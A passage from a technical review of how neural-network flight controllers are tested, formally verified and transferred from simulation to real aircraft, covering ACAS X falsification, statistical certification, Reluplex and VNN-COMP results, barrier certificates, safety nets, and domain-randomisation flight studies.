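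The method was first used on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found 18 with a near mid-air collision, defined as a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to the first alert. In others, a pilot initially manoeuvred against the instruction, which is rare in practice. Because the search was designed to find near-collisions, the 18% figure is not a failure rate. Random simulation of about six million encounters with a version of ACAS X gave a near-collision probability of 0.017%.

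When a search finds no failures, engineers cannot tell whether the system is safe or the search was too weak. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives the same warning about importance sampling. It also reports that researchers have since applied the search method to flight management systems.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs a new system alongside an old one and searches for failures that occur only in the new one. It would suit learned controllers well, because retraining can break behaviour that used to work.

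### A proposal for statistical certification

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators certify neural networks by sampling. The regulator would first set an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of input disturbances to cover. The developer would then have to show that an upper bound on the network's failure rate is no higher than δ. This would make the choice of acceptable risk public, and anyone could repeat the test without seeing inside the network.

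The calculation was designed for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. It disturbs an input at random many times and each time records the network's highest confidence in a wrong category. If these scores follow a bell curve, directly or after a standard transformation, the curve's tail gives the probability of an error. The method averages this probability over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can lie from the true one.

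The weakest assumption is that the scores follow a bell curve. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 scores seldom includes one beyond four, so testing the sample's fit cannot show whether the curve holds at six. Levy and Perl report that the estimates differed by less than 1% from exact calculations on collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons. That is good accuracy for common errors, but it does not test the estimates for errors as rare as one in a billion.

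Hoeffding's margin is very wide for rare events. To bring it down to δ with confidence 1 − α, the developer needs

n = ln(1/α)/(2δ²)

samples. For δ = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸, about half a billion times as many as a failure-free test needs at the same confidence. A developer processing a billion samples per second would need 73 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative and could reject networks that are safe enough.

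The worked example, a camera system for emergency braking in cars, has no measured results. It also sets δ per hour of operation, while the method estimates errors per input. At ten images per second, an hour contains 36,000 inputs, so if any single error could cause an accident, the limit per image would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The certificate would not cover inputs outside the agreed range or deliberate attacks. It also would not cover how commands combine over time, which is a more serious gap for a flight controller. One slightly wrong elevator command is usually harmless, but a series of individually reasonable commands can build into an oscillation. Engineers could adapt the method by treating a whole simulated flight as one sample, but the certificate would then be only as reliable as the simulator.

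The part of Levy and Perl's proposal that divides the total risk among conditions carries over easily. It multiplies the failure probability in each condition by how often that condition occurs. If icing takes up 1% of flight hours and the controller fails once per million hours of icing, icing alone contributes 10⁻⁸ failures per flight hour, ten times a budget of 10⁻⁹.

### Simulator credibility

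Checking that a simulator's software works is separate from checking that it resembles the aircraft. Iscan and Temiz's automated tests confirm that their simulator gives the same result every time and rejects invalid settings, but the tests do not validate its aerodynamics.

To validate a simulator, engineers feed it the control inputs recorded in a flight or on a test rig and compare its response with the recorded one. They should use recordings that played no part in tuning the model. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) covers such assessments. Its ratings run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a summary by the software company Validas. The top rating for validation requires a good match with real data for all outputs across the full range of operation. This is hard to achieve for learned controllers meant for deep stalls or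 damaged aircraft, where flight data are scarce. In a presentation on the original standard, NASA (2010) explained that the scale rates the rigour of the process, not credibility itself. A high rating therefore does not guarantee a small error in a particular manoeuvre. NASA's latest handbook (2025) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

Engineers also need to state how uncertain the simulator is. EASA's *MODEL-SI* (2024), a research project on simulating drones and similar aircraft, distinguishes between uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, such as flight conditions with no data, and uncertainty caused by randomness, such as sensor noise. To see how uncertainty affects safety, engineers run the simulation many times, each time drawing new values for the uncertain quantities from their possible ranges. For example, if flight data determine the elevator's effectiveness only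 to within 10%, the controller has to pass at both 90% and 110% of the nominal value.

The project also shows why simulators contain compromises. Its most detailed flow simulations with turning rotors required too much computation to build a database in 20 months. The researchers instead trained a network on data from a simple model and refined it with data from a more detailed one. The average error was about 3%, though errors at particular points could be much larger.

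*Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World*, a paper on autonomous driving, points out that a controller that has learned to exploit errors in its simulator performs better in simulation than in reality. Testing in the same simulator cannot reveal this problem, but engineers can reduce the risk by testing in a simulator not used in training. A second model can give a different result. One of Neumark's policies, for example, oscillated indefinitely in a linear model of the Citation but settled in a nonlinear one. The second simulator also needs its own data, because two programs that use the same aerodynamic tables will share any error in them.

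## Mathematical proofs about neural-network controllers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, so it covers the conditions between the points that simulations test.

Engineers can try to prove a property of the network alone (open loop) or of the network and the aircraft together (closed loop). An open-loop proof might show that the network never commands more than 2 degrees of elevator when the pitch error is below 1 degree. A closed-loop proof might show that the angle of attack never exceeds 10 degrees while the network controls the aircraft. Safety depends on the closed-loop property, but the open-loop property is much easier to prove.

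### Bounding a network's output

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the main methods. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

u = h₁ + h₂

where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that u is an elevator command in degrees and must never exceed 2.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest value through the network, layer by layer. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each hidden unit outputs at most 2, and u is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because interval arithmetic does not account for h₁ reaching 2 only when x₂ = −1, and h₂ only when x₂ = 1.

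Branching divides the inputs into parts and repeats the calculation for each. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ at most 2, so u is at most 3. The other half gives the same bound. In general, dividing x₂ into strips of width w gives a bound of 2 + w, so four strips are enough to prove the requirement. Proving a limit of 2.01 would take 200 strips, and no number of strips would prove a limit of exactly 2.

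Tighter bounds reduce the need for branching. Linear bound propagation bounds each hidden unit from above with a straight line. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for both units cancels x₂ and gives u ≤ x₁ + 2, so no branching is needed to show that u is at most 3.

An exact solver considers whether each unit is on (its input is positive) or off (its output is zero). In each combination, the network is a simple linear formula:

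- With both units on, u = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- With only h₁ on, u = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- With only h₂ on, u = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- With both units off, u = 0.

The true maximum is therefore 2, which the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1. If the limit were 1.5, the solver would return one of these inputs as a counterexample, and engineers could run it through the network to confirm the violation.

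A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Neumark's pitch controller, with two layers of 64 units, has up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

In practice, solvers can skip most combinations. If the bounds show that a unit's input is always positive, the solver can ignore the unit's off state. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, first lets units violate the max formula and then repairs the violations one by one. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

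### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this research developed around ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original design looked up each decision in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified avionics. Researchers trained 45 neural networks, each with 300 hidden units, to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

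Earlier assurance work on the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties that the networks should have and checked them with Reluplex.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear" scores well | 45 | Proved for 41; timed out on 4 |
| Similar encounters: "clear" never scores worst | 36 | Proved for 1; violated in 35 |
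| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | Four proved, one violated, one timed out |

The 35 violations were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The remaining violation was a real disagreement with the table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

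Reluplex proved the first property for 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours per network. Tools have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The fastest usually took a few seconds, using a graphics processor.

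None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will avoid a collision, and advice that is sensible at each moment can still produce an unsafe flight path. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran found encounters in which an early version of the networks led to a collision, even with perfect sensors, immediate responses and an intruder that flew straight.

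### Following the aircraft

Closed-loop reachability starts with a set of possible aircraft states. A tool bounds the network's commands over that set, then uses a model of the aircraft to bound the states the aircraft could reach by the next step. The tool repeats this for the required time. If none of the resulting sets overlaps the unsafe region, the modeled aircraft stays safe for that time, whichever state in the original set it starts in.

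Small excesses in the bounds can accumulate quickly. Take the simple loop used earlier to describe damage, with full control effectiveness and ten updates per second:

e_next = e + 0.1u, where u = −e

If the error e starts between −1 and 1, it lies within ±0.9 after one step and ±0.35 after ten. Interval arithmetic also bounds u within ±1 but doesn't account for u always opposing e. The computed bounds on e therefore grow to ±1.1 after one step and ±2.6 after ten, so a stable loop appears to diverge.

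Reachability tools avoid much of this by using shapes that preserve the relationship between state and command. CORA and NNV, two tools in VNN-COMP, use shapes called zonotopes and star sets. The extra accuracy takes more computation at every step, and a controller that updates 100 times a second needs 1,000 steps for ten seconds of flight. Delays and internal memory also add variables to the state.

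Closed-loop tools have their own annual comparison. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2026 edition. In the 2025 edition, participants applied five tools to 12 benchmarks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the narrow range of properties that tools can express as current challenges for the whole field.

### Lyapunov functions, barriers and k-induction

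Reachability analysis normally covers a fixed length of time. But in the simple loop, the set of errors after one step (±0.9) lies inside the starting set (±1), so the error can never leave it. Certificates generalise this idea. They are functions of the aircraft's state that prove a property for all time, without computing the aircraft's motion step by step.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory. For the loop de/dt = −b·k·e, where b is the effectiveness of the control surface and k is the controller's gain, V = e² works because

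dV/dt = 2e·(de/dt) = −2bk·e²

which is negative for every non-zero error if b and k are positive. This one calculation covers a healthy control surface and one with 10% of its effectiveness. It does not cover a reversed control, where b is negative and V grows.

A barrier function B proves that the system never enters an unsafe state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give the conditions:

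- B ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- B < 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B ≥ 0, dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The last condition lets B fall, but not below zero. Suppose the pitch error must stay within 10 degrees and a disturbance of d degrees per second acts on it, so that de/dt = −b·k·e + d. Take B = 100 − e². At an error of 10 degrees, the lowest possible value of dB/dt is 200bk − 20|d|, so the barrier holds if

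|d| ≤ 10bk

With k = 1 per second, the healthy aircraft can tolerate a disturbance of 10 degrees per second, but an aircraft with 10% of its control effectiveness can tolerate only 1 degree per second.

Engineers can rarely find such a formula for a neural-network controller by hand, so researchers often train another network to act as the certificate, sometimes together with the controller. A verifier searches for states that violate the conditions and adds any it finds to the training data. Training and checking alternate until the verifier proves the certificate valid or time runs out.

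Henzinger and colleagues warn that the computation needed to find and check a certificate grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10¹² points for six variables and 10²⁴ for the 12 that describe a rigid aircraft's position, velocity, attitude and rotation. They propose checking the certificate during operation instead, and only for states the system could soon reach.

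Engineers can also use induction to prove that a property holds for all time. In ordinary induction, they show that the property holds at the start and that whenever it holds at one step, it holds at the next. In k-induction, they show that it holds for the first k steps and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it holds at the next step.

Suppose the next error is the average of the current error and the previous one, which the controller has stored. Engineers want to prove that the error stays within ±1. Ordinary induction fails because it has to allow for a current error of 1 and a stored error of 100, which can never occur together but would give a next error of 50.5. With k = 2, the proof also assumes that the previous error was within ±1, so the average must be too. Controllers with delays or memory may need larger values of k, and each extra step adds another copy of the network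 to the calculation.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) presents controllers for space vehicles designed with verification in mind. The team used k-induction to prove liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, such as arrival at a target. Liveness matters because a controller that never moves may satisfy every safety property. The paper also describes certificates that combine Lyapunov and barrier functions. Several reachability methods the team tried failed to provide the guarantees they wanted. An aircraft would probably be even harder to verify, because its model also has to include aerodynamic forces.

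### What verification tools can handle

The best neural-network verification tools now solve most of the main-track problems in their competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branching, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

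The table shows the 2026 benchmarks closest to aircraft control.

| Benchmark | Question | Inputs | Problems | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Does the network give suitable turn advice? | 5 | 186 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | Does an aircraft's taxiing controller stay close to a simpler model? | 4 | 60 | 9 |
| Cersyve | Is a neural safety certificate valid for every state? | 2–6 | 12 | 3 |
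| LSNC-ReLU | Is a Lyapunov function valid for a quadrotor controller? | 6 | 80 | 2 |
| Collins RUL | Are estimates of a part's remaining life consistent? | 400–800 | 62 | 7 |

The number of weights in a typical flight controller is no longer the main obstacle to open-loop proofs. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, nearly three times as many as Neumark's policy. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although those problems involved small changes to particular images. A flight controller needs proofs that cover a much wider range of inputs and usually the closed loop as well.

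The Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks address the closed loop by combining the controller, certificate and dynamics into one network. The LSNC-ReLU quadrotor moves in only two dimensions, and a small network approximates its equations of motion. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and no other tool solved more than nine.

No benchmark includes an engine or inlet controller. The nearest is Collins RUL, whose networks help plan maintenance by estimating how long parts such as bearings, pumps and engines will last.

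The tools can be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN error came in a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Engineers can reduce this risk by using two independent tools. A stronger safeguard would be for each tool to output a proof that a separate program could check, which the organisers name as a long-term goal.

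Many verification methods treat numbers as exact, but a flight computer rounds them, so a network could slightly exceed a limit that a tool has proved. A simple precaution is to prove a stricter limit, such as 4.99 degrees when the requirement is 5. Verifiers can also round their own calculations. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex could not fully guarantee its results for this reason.

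### Safety nets

If engineers have a trusted table of correct answers, they can check the network's output against every entry. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance advice. They compared 49 networks with reference tables containing about 38.6 million entries in total.

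A smaller table, called the safety net, stores the correct answer wherever a network disagrees with the reference. The computer checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system therefore matches the reference at every grid point, although a less accurate network needs a larger safety net.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between network and reference | 99.65% | 97.77% |
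| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Christensen and colleagues estimate that a system using only the full lookup table would need at least 4,096 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes). Their comparison favours the compressed systems, because HCAS and VCAS cover much less than the full standards. HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second.

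The guarantee applies only at the grid points. The system moves any other input to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between entries. Christensen and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 study that divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network throughout each box. That method covers inputs between grid points, but the study fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value of the time to loss of vertical separation.

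In both versions, "correct" means that the system agrees with the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the safety net's advice does too.

Safety nets are harder to apply to a flight controller. A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually has no table of correct commands to be compared with. Even if it had one, checking six inputs at 100 levels each would require 10¹² comparisons. Rounding inputs to the nearest grid point would also make the commands jump. With pitch error in steps of 0.2 degrees, a controller as steep as Neumark's linear one would change its elevator command by up to 2.9 degrees between neighbouring points, far more than the Citation's elevator can move in one control step. Safety nets are therefore better suited to compressing an existing table of discrete decisions than to checking a learned control law.

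### The aircraft in the proof

A closed-loop proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft. In the barrier example, the pitch error stays within 10 degrees only if the disturbance is at most 10bk. The disturbance has to include errors in the model as well as gusts. The proof cannot establish how large these are, so they have to be measured on the physical aircraft, its actuators and its sensors.

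The proof also covers only the effects included in the model. In the model of the simple loop, the control surface responds immediately, so the Lyapunov function doesn't rule out the oscillations that a rate limit can cause. The stability proof for the Citation X controller doesn't rule them out either.

Engineers can allow for uncertainty by proving the property for a range of models. Such a proof covers every value in the range, unlike simulations run only at its two ends. A wider range protects against larger errors but makes the proof harder and may include aircraft that the controller cannot fly safely.

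## The gap between simulation and the physical aircraft

The simulation gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the physical aircraft that change how a controller behaves. It limits what simulated tests and mathematical proofs can show about the aircraft. Training adds to the problem by fitting the policy to the simulator's timing and aerodynamics. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) reports that the developers of Neuroflight trained dozens of policies that performed well in simulation, but only one could control the real drone.

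### How each source appears in a time trace

To find the cause of a gap, engineers compare recordings of commands, control-surface positions and aircraft motion with the simulator's predictions.

| Source | Typical sign in the recording |
|---|---|
| Delay | The response starts late, then overshoots and swings |
| Sensor noise | Fine jitter in the measurement, often larger in the command |
| Sensor bias | The measured angle settles on target, but the true angle settles a constant distance away |
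| Actuator lag | The surface follows the command with rounded corners |
| Rate limit | The surface moves in straight ramps of equal slope |
| Wrong aerodynamic coefficients | The response has the wrong size or damping, or differs between left and right |
| Flexible structure | A fast ripple at a nearly constant frequency |
| Gusts | The aircraft moves before any command |
| Computer timing | Samples repeat, go missing or arrive at uneven intervals |

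Different simulation errors can cause the same problem in flight. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) describe the first flights of a learned controller on a 3.8-kilogram flying wing. The aircraft oscillated so much in pitch that they had to halve the policy's outputs to keep it in the air. They suspected that the simulator overestimated the aircraft's natural damping, but cutting the simulator's damping coefficient to a tenth removed only part of the oscillation. Adding delay to the simulation then produced similar oscillations. A policy trained with a delay of 100 milliseconds flew almost without oscillation, although the team estimated the real delay at about 10 milliseconds.

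Training with excess delay forces the policy to keep a larger phase margin, which protects it against lag from any source. The success of this fix therefore does not prove that delay was the whole cause.

The same aircraft rolled left more slowly than right. The simulator had overestimated the propeller's torque, so the policy had learned to counteract a torque that the real propeller barely produced. With a new policy trained without the torque, the aircraft rolled more evenly in a brief flight test.

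Vibration can corrupt sensor measurements. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha et al., 2025), propeller vibration on racing quadrotors flying at high speed pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. Mounting the flight controller on gel pads solved the problem.

### The Delft transfer study

Neumark prepared a pitch controller for flight on the Cessna Citation by simulating the transfer to the aircraft, but did not fly it. He trained the policies on a linear model of the aircraft at one speed (90 metres per second), one mass (4,500 kilograms) and one altitude (2,000 metres), then used a more detailed nonlinear model in place of the real aircraft.

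Neumark switched four effects on and off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations:

- Noise and bias. For example, the measured pitch angle is wrong by a constant 0.23 degrees.
- Delay. Sensor delays on the Citation range from 10 milliseconds for control-surface positions to 300 for airspeed and altitude. The pitch policy uses neither airspeed nor altitude, so its longest sensor delay is 100 milliseconds, for angle of attack. The elevator command also arrives 10 milliseconds late.
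- Elevator lag. The elevator covers 63% of the distance to a new command in 77 milliseconds.
- The elevator's rate limit of 20 degrees per second.

The study compared three controllers, the linear one described earlier and two neural networks. One network was feedforward, so it computed each command from the current inputs alone. The other contained a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which retains information about earlier measurements by carrying internal values from one step to the next.

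Both networks trained with elevator lag but without the other three effects. Training with the rate limit gave poor results because random trial commands hardly moved the elevator, which takes 1.6 seconds to cross its 32-degree range.

To pass, a controller had to keep its tracking error below 10% of the average command and its control activity below 0.1 radians per second. The table shows how each controller performed in the training conditions and on the nonlinear model with all four effects. The last column shows how many combinations each controller passed on the nonlinear model.

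| Controller and command | Training conditions: error, activity | All four effects: error, activity | Passed, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, sine wave | 5.9%, 0.029 | 6.9%, 0.067 | 16 |
| LSTM, step | 7.1%, 0.038 | 8.9%, 0.098 | 16 |
| Feedforward, sine wave | 6.6%, 0.016 | 8.8%, 0.38 | 4 |
| Feedforward, step | 8.1%, 0.026 | 11.5%, 0.39 | 2 |
| Linear, sine wave | 4.6%, 0.026 | 71.3%, 0.27 | 4 |
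| Linear, step | 5.6%, 0.045 | 55.6%, 0.29 | 3 |

The feedforward policy failed whenever the sensors were noisy or the elevator had no lag. With no lag and no other effects, its control activity on the sine wave reached 7.8 radians per second, 78 times the limit. The policy had trained with a slower elevator, and the faster one caused one of its worst oscillations. Neumark attributes the LSTM policy's smoother commands to its memory, which lets it separate noise from real motion and infer how fast the elevator is moving. A 50-millisecond command delay kept the feedforward policy oscillating on the linear model, but with the same delay the LSTM policy's oscillation died out in about four seconds.

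The comparison is less fair to the linear controller because Neumark tuned it without the rate limit. Neumark also found that lowering its inner-loop gain made its response to delay similar to the LSTM policy's. This set of gains fails, but a retuned linear controller might pass.

The LSTM policy also passed only narrowly, with control activity on the step command 2% below the limit. Only two of the ten LSTM training runs produced a policy that passed with all four effects, even on the linear model with a sine-wave command. Tracking error is based on the measured pitch angle, so it does not penalize any controller for the constant 0.23-degree bias, which none of them could remove. The LSTM policy also flicked the elevator at the start of each run, before its memory had filled, which would be a nuisance whenever a pilot switched it on in flight.

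A larger limitation is that the stand-in closely resembles the training model. The Citation behaves almost linearly in normal flight, and the two models gave similar results for most combinations. The study is therefore good evidence about the four effects that Neumark modelled, but it provides little evidence about effects missing from both models. It did not test gusts or other speeds, masses or altitudes. The simulation also updated every sensor 100 times a second, whereas the Citation's real pitch-angle sensor updates 52 times a second.

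### Fitting the simulator to measurements

The most direct way to narrow the gap is to make the simulator more accurate. In system identification, engineers fly the aircraft through manoeuvres that excite its motion, then choose the model's coefficients to minimise the squared differences between predicted and measured accelerations. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* used three such flights. It estimated the aircraft's mass distribution more crudely, by treating the fuselage as a box and the wing as a flat plate.

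Fitting assumes that the equations have the right form and that the flights covered the conditions that matter. If the equations omit a friction term, regression spreads its effect over the other coefficients. Good laboratory data are not always enough either. Bøhn and colleagues compared a model based on wind-tunnel tests and flow simulations with flight data and found that it predicted the pitching moment poorly.

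### Domain randomisation and its cost

Domain randomisation accepts that some error will remain. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass, drag and delay, and training maximises the average return over all the draws:

maximise E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

where π is the policy, J is its return and ξ is the set of simulator values, drawn from a chosen distribution p. The method assumes that the real aircraft lies inside the chosen ranges or close to them. Because it maximises an average, it does not guarantee good behaviour for every aircraft in the range.

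Recent drone work typically varies simulation parameters by about 10% either way. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies thrust, drag and inertia by 10%, mass by 5% and actuation delay up to 40 milliseconds. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) varies thrust by 10% and draws a delay of 30 to 40 milliseconds for each episode.

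Wider ranges make the controller more conservative. In the simple loop de/dt = −b·k·e, where e is the error, suppose that delay makes the aircraft oscillate if b·k exceeds 1 per second. If the control effectiveness b may vary by 10% around 1, the gain k can be at most 1/1.1, or 0.91. If b may vary by 50%, k can be at most 0.67. The nominal aircraft, with b = 1, then corrects errors 27% more slowly than it would with the 10% range, and an aircraft with b = 0.5 corrects them at only 0.33 per second. A policy without memory has to make this compromise because it cannot estimate b from the aircraft's past responses.

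Experiments show the same drawback. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), a four-legged robot trotted at up to 0.9 metres per second with randomisation and 1.1 without it. Some of the randomised policies had learned to tolerate delays that did not occur on the robot, whose latency was under 4 milliseconds, and they performed worse in other respects. Bøhn and colleagues still found it worthwhile to add delay in training because their aircraft would otherwise oscillate.

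*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a ground vehicle. Randomising tyre friction more widely made laps longer but kept the vehicle closer to the track. Randomising all the vehicle's parameters gave longer laps and more time off the track than randomising friction alone. The study concludes that randomisation cannot fully make up for an inaccurate model.

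Engineers therefore do better to fit the model first and then randomise what remains uncertain, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends for precise tasks. The textbook also warns against drawing implausible combinations of values. A heavier aircraft usually has more inertia, for example, so drawing mass and inertia independently produces some aircraft that nobody could build. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a race-winning drone whose developers first fitted the model to high-speed flight data, then chose the width of the randomisation ranges as a compromise between robustness and performance.

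*Sim-to-real transfer for fixed-wing uncrewed aerial vehicle* (Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor, 2022) compared the remedies on a fixed-wing model aircraft that could only pitch around a shaft in a wind tunnel. The team trained one policy on a simple linear model, one on a model that included friction, and one on the linear model with its main aerodynamic coefficients varied by 40%. The first policy transferred badly, and the other two transferred well. When the team then added weights, doubled the elevator's area or deflected the aileron, only the policy trained with varied coefficients maintained its performance. Modelling friction had therefore helped only while the aircraft still matched the model.

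### Memory, learned corrections and training on hardware

Memory can reduce the compromise that randomisation imposes. A policy that can compare its recent commands with the motion that followed can adjust to a weak elevator or a slow actuator without changing its weights. Memory also helps with delay. Neumark explains that a constant delay does not harm the learning problem if the policy also receives every command issued during the delay, which means ten past commands for a total delay of 100 milliseconds at 100 steps per second. An LSTM layer can retain this information without the extra inputs.

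The evidence that memory helps learned controllers is mixed. In Bøhn and colleagues' simulations, policies that received the last ten measurements learned quickly, but a version that received only the current one never learned to stabilise the aircraft consistently. But Ferede and colleagues added past states and actions to the inputs of their racing policies and found no clear improvement. An external camera system tracked their quadrotors and the policies received the propeller speeds directly, so there may have been less to infer from past data.

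A learned residual model corrects the simulator. Engineers keep the physical equations and train a second network on the remaining error:

x_next = f(x, u) + g(x, u)

Here f is the original simulator, g is the learned correction, x is the aircraft's state and u is the command. The correction can capture effects that are hard to express as equations, such as the airflow between a propeller and a wing. This approach assumes that the flight data cover the states the policy will visit. Outside the data g extrapolates, and training may steer the policy towards states where errors in g make it appear to perform better than it would on the aircraft.

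Fine-tuning continues the training on the real aircraft. *Skill Transfer and Discovery for Sim-to-Real Learning* (2024) applies this to a quadrotor. Training in simulation produces a set of basic skills, and training in the real world combines and extends them to handle effects such as motor response and the air cushion near the ground. To improve stability, the learning adjusts a conventional controller. This approach assumes that early mistakes are survivable, which is reasonable for a small drone but not for a business jet. Engineers also have to repeat the tests and proofs, as they do after any retraining.

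Another option is to use a learned policy for only part of the control task, so that less has to transfer from simulation to the aircraft. *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces only the outer, path-following loop with a learned policy and keeps conventional controllers to stabilise attitude and rotation. The policy was trained entirely in simulation and then flew the real vehicle. The inner loops correct many small differences between the model and the vehicle before they affect the policy.

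### Measured transfers to real flight

Bøhn and colleagues' flights in September 2021 were an early demonstration of a learned controller on a fixed-wing aircraft. After the changes to training, the policy responded to step commands about as well as the conventional controller in ArduPlane, a widely used open-source autopilot. By the smoothness score described earlier, its commands were 2% rougher than the conventional controller's in roll and 44% rougher in pitch. The two were compared in winds of about 12.5 metres per second, 70% of the aircraft's cruising speed. The learned controller also flew the aircraft after the team had repaired structural damage with a new wing and duct tape, although the repairs had changed the control-surface positions needed for steady flight.

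One remaining fault was that the roll and pitch angles settled at a constant offset from their targets in flight, which had not happened in simulation. The policy received the accumulated error as an input, but its learned response to that input did not transfer to the aircraft. The team removed the offset by estimating it and adding the estimate to the command.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) reports no such offset for the algorithms it compared on an uncrewed aircraft, but for every algorithm, a tracking measure that weights later errors more heavily was 35–60% worse in the experiments than in simulation. The aircraft still reached its targets but took longer to settle.

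Ferede and colleagues measured the effect of randomisation most clearly. They fitted models to two racing quadrotors, trained policies with different randomisation ranges and flew each policy three times for 12 seconds. The table gives the average results for the larger quadrotor.

| Randomisation | Gates passed, simulated | Gates passed, real | Mean speed, simulated (m/s) | Mean speed, real (m/s) |
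|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 10 | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 58 | 46 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| 20% | 58 | 48 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 48 | 42 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Ranges covering both quadrotors | 53 | 46 | 9.1 | 7.8 |

The policy trained without randomisation had the best simulated score but failed on the real course, so choosing by simulated score would have picked the worst policy. Widening the randomisation range from 10% to 30% reduced the loss on transfer to the real course from 20% to 13% of the gates, but the policies also flew more slowly. The policy trained on the widest ranges flew both quadrotors, while the policies trained for one quadrotor crashed in nearly every simulated run on the other.

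Recent fixed-wing results are encouraging but less detailed. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Evolving Flight Controller for Fixed-Wing Uncrewed Aircraft* (2025), Shukla, Benyamen and colleagues used a deliberately simple linear model to train a policy to hold speed and altitude, then tested it in 15 flights. The interception policy, which commands the throttle and control surfaces directly, flew through a virtual target on five of six passes, but the rudder oscillated. The policy received data only 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 in training. The lower rate adds delay, which may have contributed to the oscillation.

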